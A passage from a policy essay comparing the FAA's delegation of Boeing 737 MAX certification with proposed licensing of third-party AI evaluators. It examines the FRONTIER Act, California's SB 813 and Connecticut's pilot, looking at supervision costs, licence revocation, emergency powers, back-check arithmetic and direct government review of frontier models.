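The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint these delegates individually, and they dealt directly with its engineers. From 2009, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing chose its own delegates, and they reported to Boeing managers. The FAA supervised the delegates as a unit, with about 45 staff for roughly 1,500 Boeing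 employees.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without the pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor at a time. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail much further. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. Some FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilots' training did not. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died.

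In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 per cent of the Boeing delegates who answered said they had felt undue pressure. The AI cases described earlier involve a milder form of the same problem, since developers still largely decide which staff and records an outside evaluator sees.

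Government inspectors had warned about the FAA's supervision well before the crashes. The inspector general reported in 2011 that the agency needed a better way to assess the risks of delegation, and in 2015 that it had no effective process for deciding how many supervisors it needed or where to send them. Hadfield and Clark describe the oversight as grossly underfunded. Congress nonetheless passed a law in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash, that encouraged the FAA to delegate more.

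Ignorance explains only part of the FAA's failure. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already sent pilots a warning, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. More inspectors alone would not have changed that decision.

In 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve individual delegates, required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and protected delegates from interference. An expert panel created by the same law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganised unit still left room for retaliation, such as through decisions about pay. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019, and only began to return part of that work in 2025.

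Licensed AI evaluators would be separate companies, which should make them harder for a developer to manage than Boeing's delegates were. But a supervisor that sees only evaluators' reports could lose touch with the technology, as parts of the FAA did. Its staff should regularly test models themselves, even when they have no reason to doubt an evaluator.

### Powers and resources under the new laws

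The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary strong powers to obtain information. An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, leaving the developer less opportunity to negotiate over the final text. The Under Secretary could also demand the supporting material and order further assessments.

The bill is much weaker on resources. It authorises no money for supervision, sets no minimum number of technical staff, and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering large developers. After writing the licensing rules, the Under Secretary would have to judge applicants, read every IVO's reports and review incidents. A small, capable office might manage the reading, but it could not also repeat 42 per cent of the evaluations without hiring outsiders, and the bill doesn't specify who would pay them.

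California has assigned supervision of the evaluators to its Government Operations Agency, which mainly oversees departments that run the state's own administration, such as computing and personnel. The agency can suspend or end an IVO's designation and will receive annual reports. Because SB 813 is voluntary, the workload may be light at first. The November recommendations would give state regulators the evaluators' unredacted findings, the minimum that a supervisor of compulsory evaluations would need.

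Connecticut's consumer protection department, which licenses trades such as plumbing and pharmacy, is responsible for the state's pilot. It has experience with incompetent licensees but not with testing AI models. The pilot is limited to five evaluators, which makes supervising them manageable. The state could use the pilot to measure how many hours of expert time supervision takes, which nobody yet knows.

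### Whether government would revoke a licence

The FRONTIER Act lists findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence, including that models it verified failed to achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation. The IVO has a defence if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer then failed to carry out. This is sensible, since an evaluator shouldn't lose its licence because its client ignored good advice. But it could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, leaving developers and officials to work out which ones matter.

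A court might overturn a revocation made on this ground, because the decision to revoke would depend on the bill's vague weighing of benefits against risks. It would be easier to prove that an IVO had skipped tests it promised in its plan, so the government may punish bad procedure much more often than bad judgement.

The bill also relies too much on revocation. It protects IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, and its section on IVOs sets no fine for one that knowingly misrepresents its findings. The bill doesn't mention suspension either, although the regulations could add lesser penalties. If officials can only close an evaluator or do nothing, they will often do nothing, especially when there are too few evaluators to lose one.

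If government revoked a licence, the evaluator's clients would have to find a replacement, and its honest staff might lose their jobs. Government would also have to decide what to do about the models the evaluator had approved. If the approvals stood, users and the public would bear the risk that some were mistaken. If they lapsed at once, this would disrupt developers and the customers who depended on their models, most of whom had done nothing wrong. A better rule would keep the approvals in force briefly while other evaluators re-examined the models, starting with the most dangerous. Each evaluator could name a successor in advance and keep its files in a form the successor could use.

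Government could also punish the people responsible and leave the organisation in business. The PCAOB can bar individual auditors as well as firms. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lead assessor would have to sign each IVO report, so the regulations could allow the Under Secretary to bar that person for a serious failure. Officials would probably use this power more readily than a power to close the organisation, and it would frighten the person who decides whether to sign. Barring the lead assessor would not be enough if senior managers had ordered the leniency.

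### Neglect, and taking over after an accident

Hadfield and Clark name government neglect of supervision as one of two political failures that could ruin a regulatory market. Their main examples are Boeing and the credit rating agencies before 2008. Neglect is tempting because it saves money immediately, while the harm may not appear for years. Developers and evaluators are unlikely to complain, and a government that wants its companies to stay ahead of China's may see close supervision as a handicap.

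Legislators can make neglect more visible by requiring the agency to do a minimum number of back-checks each year and publish the results. They can also let someone outside the agency audit its supervision. The inspector general's reports on the FAA show that warnings may change little, but they made it harder for officials to claim later that they had not been told.

In the opposite failure, a serious accident puts government under pressure to take over, and legislators begin to dictate the details of testing instead of setting outcomes. Hadfield and Clark worry that even the expectation of a takeover could do damage, because developers would have less reason to cooperate with an evaluator that might soon lose its authority. Investors would also hesitate to fund a new testing method if Congress might make a different one compulsory.

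Government is sometimes right to intervene after an accident. The FAA, for example, corrected a failed delegation when it took back the authority to issue final certificates for the Boeing 737 MAX. But government may rewrite the rules before anyone knows what went wrong, and force every evaluator to test for the last accident. American aviation reduces this risk by having a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigate crashes. A similar investigator for AI could examine the supervisor's mistakes as well as the evaluator's, and legislators could wait for its findings before changing testing methods.

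The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers would also let the government respond to a single dangerous model without taking over the evaluators' work. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days and, after a fuller finding, for 90 days at a time. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. That would limit a president's ability to improvise, but Congress could still pass a new law.

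These powers begin very late. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants government to be able to make companies close gaps "early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill doesn't penalise developers for refusing to carry out an IVO's recommendations, although the regulations might require corrective action in some circumstances. If officials could order specific repairs, they could act on a warning before their only options were to ignore it or shut the model down.

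### Five or ten evaluators instead of 1,000 companies

Hadfield and Clark's reply to doubts about government's capacity is that it might have to supervise only five or ten evaluators instead of 1,000 companies. The break-even calculation shows why this could work. Suppose that ten evaluators share 1,000 developers equally, that all clients are worth the same, and that an evaluator loses its licence if government discovers one false approval. A refusal raises the chance of losing one client by 50 percentage points, as before, but a discovered false approval now costs the evaluator all 100 of its clients. The break-even chance of discovery is therefore:

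0.5 × 1 client ÷ 100 clients = 0.5%

If a back-check succeeds 60 per cent of the time, government needs to repeat only 0.8 per cent of evaluations. With two evaluations per developer each year, that is about 17 out of 2,000.

If four evaluators share six developers in a small market, each evaluator has an average of 1.5 clients. The break-even chance is then 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33 per cent, and the government must repeat 56 per cent of evaluations, about seven out of 12. Supervision therefore saves the government less than half the work of evaluating every company directly, compared with more than 99 per cent in the large market.

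The large-market figure is too optimistic if government wouldn't close an evaluator with 100 clients over one mistake. But the comparison shows that Hadfield and Clark's argument depends on each evaluator having many clients, which is plausible for hiring software and very unlikely for frontier models. The number of organisations can also be a misleading guide to how hard they are to supervise. Boeing was only one company, and the FAA still couldn't keep up with what its delegates there were doing.

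### Having government review the models itself

If government has to repeat half of the evaluations, it could do all of them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and says third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse on X, which relays reports in the *Washington Examiner*. An earlier bill would have placed a similar programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience of national security research, though critics might ask why an energy agency should approve AI models.

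Direct government review would remove the client-pays model and evaluator shopping. It would also need fewer experts in total. On the earlier estimates, government would need 72 specialists to evaluate six developers. In a licensed market, the evaluators would need the same 72, and government would need about 40 more to repeat 56 per cent of their work. For bioweapon risk, government reviewers could also use classified information that private evaluators may not see.

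The extra 40 would be useful because a second team can find faults that an honest first team missed. A government reviewer would also need someone to check its work. The government might struggle to hire 72 specialists on public salaries, and Hadfield and Clark's doubts about innovation by public employees would apply to its reviewer. amuse on X compares the two designs as gates that a developer has to pass, and argues that a private market looks more independent in a hearing but may be harder to defend if a few assessors have long queues. A single public reviewer could also have a long queue, and a developer it rejected couldn't apply elsewhere.

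Direct government review does not guarantee strictness either. The FAA had full authority over the Boeing 737 MAX after its first crash and let it keep flying. A government that wants to beat a foreign rival, or to please a company that invests heavily in the country, has its own reasons to approve a model whose safety is in doubt.

For frontier models, dividing the work by risk may be the strongest arrangement. Public teams could directly test whether models help with biological weapons or pose other dangers where secrecy matters and mistakes could be irreversible, while licensed evaluators examined a developer's governance, monitoring and security. Government would then need fewer specialists than for full review, and its staff would keep the practical knowledge needed to judge the private evaluators. Hadfield and Clark's original design makes more sense in larger markets, such as hiring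 software, because a few well-chosen back-checks could discipline evaluators with hundreds of clients between them.
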